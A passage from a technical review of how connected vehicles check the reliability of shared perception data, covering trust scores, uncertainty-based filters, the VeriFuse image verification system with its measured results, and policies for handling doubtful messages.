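The trust score has two further weaknesses. It rises when a sender's objects lie outside the receiver's view, so a sender can gain trust from unchecked reports. A permanently excluded sender can also return by changing its pseudonym, which resets its score to 0.7.

### What stated uncertainties are worth

A receiver can also check whether a sender's stated uncertainty is plausible for its sensors. In *Environment-aware Optimization of Track-to-Track Fusion for Collective Perception*, Volk, Gamerdinger and colleagues at the University of Tübingen measured beforehand how well a known perception system detects vehicles at each distance and in each density of fog. The receiver looks up the normal confidence and variances for the sender's situation, discards any track whose values differ too much from them, and fuses the rest by covariance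 intersection.

In one example of the benefit, two senders correctly place a car 19 m ahead, moving at 9.3 m/s. A third track, 1.4 m away, has a velocity of 25.3 m/s in the opposite direction and is reported with a very small uncertainty. The matching uses only position, so it accepts the track, and the fused estimate has the car moving backwards at 8 m/s. The third track's reported variances add up to 0.77, which is 5.28 below the normal value of 6.05. A limit of 4 or 5 on this difference therefore removes the track, while a limit of 6 lets it through.

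The filters were costly in a simulated highway scene. The table gives results with ten cooperating vehicles.

| Filter | Recall, no fog | Precision, no fog | Recall, dense fog | Precision, dense fog |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 28.0% | 56.5% | 10.9% | 68.8% |
| Sum of variances, limit 4 | 25.4% | 57.4% | 8.5% | 77.2% |
| Each variance separately | 18.4% | 73.3% | 6.3% | 91.5% |

Checking each variance removed many false objects, but without fog it also removed a third of the vehicles the system had found. With only one cooperating vehicle, recall fell from 14.1% to 2.8%.

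The check for understated uncertainty works only where uncertainty is normally large. The limit for the variance along the road is 1.5 m², and a stated variance cannot be below zero, so the difference between the normal and stated variance can exceed the limit only if the normal standard deviation is above 1.2 m. A sender that states a standard deviation of 0.1 m where 1 m is normal therefore passes. The method also requires the receiver to know each sender's sensors and software, which is unlikely between rival makes. It does not test the position itself, and objects from a sender with an accurate detector but a wrong pose pass every filter.

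Detectors often estimate their own errors poorly. Redmill and Srinivasan found that, on V2V4Real, stated and actual errors along the direction of travel differed by 47% on average, and by 34% after they fitted a correction. Heading errors were on average more than ten times as large as stated, partly because the detector confused the fronts and backs of vehicles, and were still several times as large after correction. A receiver that trusts understated errors gives the sender too much weight, and one that accepts only small stated errors favours senders that understate them. Antonopoulos and colleagues suggest treating a sender as unreliable if the standard deviation of its position is larger than the order of centimetres. That rule would exclude an ordinary car that correctly reports 1 m and accept one that wrongly reports 5 cm.

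### Sending a picture with the box

A receiver can check objects it cannot see if the sender also transmits images of them. In *VeriFuse*, Lin and colleagues have the roadside unit send camera crops and lidar data for the objects being checked. For each object, the program collects the original boxes, slightly shifted copies, and averages of the car's and roadside unit's boxes. A vision-language model, which takes images and text as input, then selects a box, rejects the object, or chooses a box and a type of correction for a fixed program to apply. The model may reject only objects that the roadside unit alone reported, so it never discards the car's own detections.

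Lin and colleagues tested the system on 544 frames from DAIR-V2X, counting only cars. The scores cover objects visible to either source.

| | AP@0.5 | AP@0.7 | False positives per frame |
|---|---|---|---|
| Vehicle alone | 0.456 | 0.312 | 0.37 |
| Non-maximum suppression | 0.476 | 0.327 | 0.90 |
| Learned selector without images | 0.483 | 0.337 | 0.96 |
| *VeriFuse* without corrections | 0.486 | 0.342 | 0.84 |
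| *VeriFuse* | 0.494 | 0.357 | 0.79 |

*VeriFuse* roughly doubled the gain in AP@0.5 and tripled the gain in AP@0.7 compared with plain suppression. It removed only about a fifth of the false positives that sharing had added, and still had twice as many false positives in total as the vehicle alone. The test also left out 56 frames with no labelled cars, where any reported car would have been a false positive.

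The corrections are small, moving the centre of a roadside box by at most 1.5 m in each direction. Lin and colleagues acknowledge that the system cannot correct global calibration errors or false matches. The receiver can confirm from an image that a car exists and still list it in the wrong lane.

*VeriFuse* is also too slow for emergencies. It takes 1,115 ms on average. In that time, a car at 50 km/h travels about 15 m, more than the 14 m it needs to stop. It sends 193 kB per frame, which at ten frames a second would require 15 Mbit/s, more than the 6 Mbit/s default of the European vehicle channel.

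### What to do with a doubtful message

When a check fails or cannot run, the receiver has four options. Their costs fall differently on hidden road users and on ordinary driving.

| Policy | Cost in hidden road users | Cost in needless braking |
|---|---|---|
| Discard the message | Loses all of the sender's warnings | None from sharing |
| Keep own confident detections and add received objects | Keeps the warnings, but possibly in the wrong place | Duplicates and false detections can still block the path |
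| Use received objects only to drive more cautiously | Slows in time but does not stop or swerve until its own sensors confirm | Slows for each false object near its path |
| Fuse fully | Keeps the warnings, but a false match can remove a road user | Ghosts can cause hard braking |

Discarding a message is the right choice when the pose is badly wrong. When Lei and colleagues simulated deliberately misleading poses, late fusion scored an AP@0.5 of 0.54 on OPV2V, compared with 0.78 for the vehicle alone, and 0.38 on DAIR-V2X, compared with 0.66. But discarding every message without a matched object would also lose messages that report only objects hidden from the receiving vehicle.

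Keeping the receiver's own detections makes most sense at close range. On V2V4Real, Redmill and Srinivasan's fusion lowered AP@0.7 from 51.7% to 46.4% within 30 m of the receiver but raised it from 4.6% to 33.4% between 50 and 100 m. *CoSDH* (2025) reports that plain late fusion on DAIR-V2X raised AP from 66.5% to 67.9% at the looser overlap threshold but lowered it from 55.5% to 50.5% at the stricter one. To limit this loss, it drops received boxes with low confidence, which may also remove a pedestrian whom the sender can only partly see. *CoMET* ranks the receiver's own boxes first, which leaves any duplicates on the list.

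Cautious driving is a suitable response to messages that are only roughly right. On V2X-Seq, late fusion with the poses available while driving raised AP@0.5 by 3.3 points, about three times its gain in AP@0.7, so the received boxes helped more with detecting cars than with locating them precisely. If a car slows gently from 50 to 30 km/h for a reported pedestrian, its braking distance at 7 m/s² falls from 14 m to 5 m. If the pedestrian does not exist, the car loses about one second by slowing down and speeding up again at 2 m/s². Repeated false reports would make this tiresome, and drivers behind might not expect the car to slow.

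Full fusion finds the most occupied cells, but it also marks more free road as occupied. In the simulated roundabout of Antonopoulos and colleagues, sharing among six vehicles with exact positions raised recall, the share of occupied cells found, from 82% to 94%. Precision, the share of cells reported as occupied that really were, fell from 94% to 88%. With 2 m of position noise, sharing raised recall from 72% to 81% and lowered precision from 74% to 70%.

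A receiver can decide how to use each message. It could fuse the objects fully when several well-spread matches agree over successive messages, drive cautiously when it has nothing to compare them with, and discard the list when its objects repeatedly appear on road that the receiver can see is empty. If it also discarded messages it could not check, it would lose many of the warnings about hidden road users.
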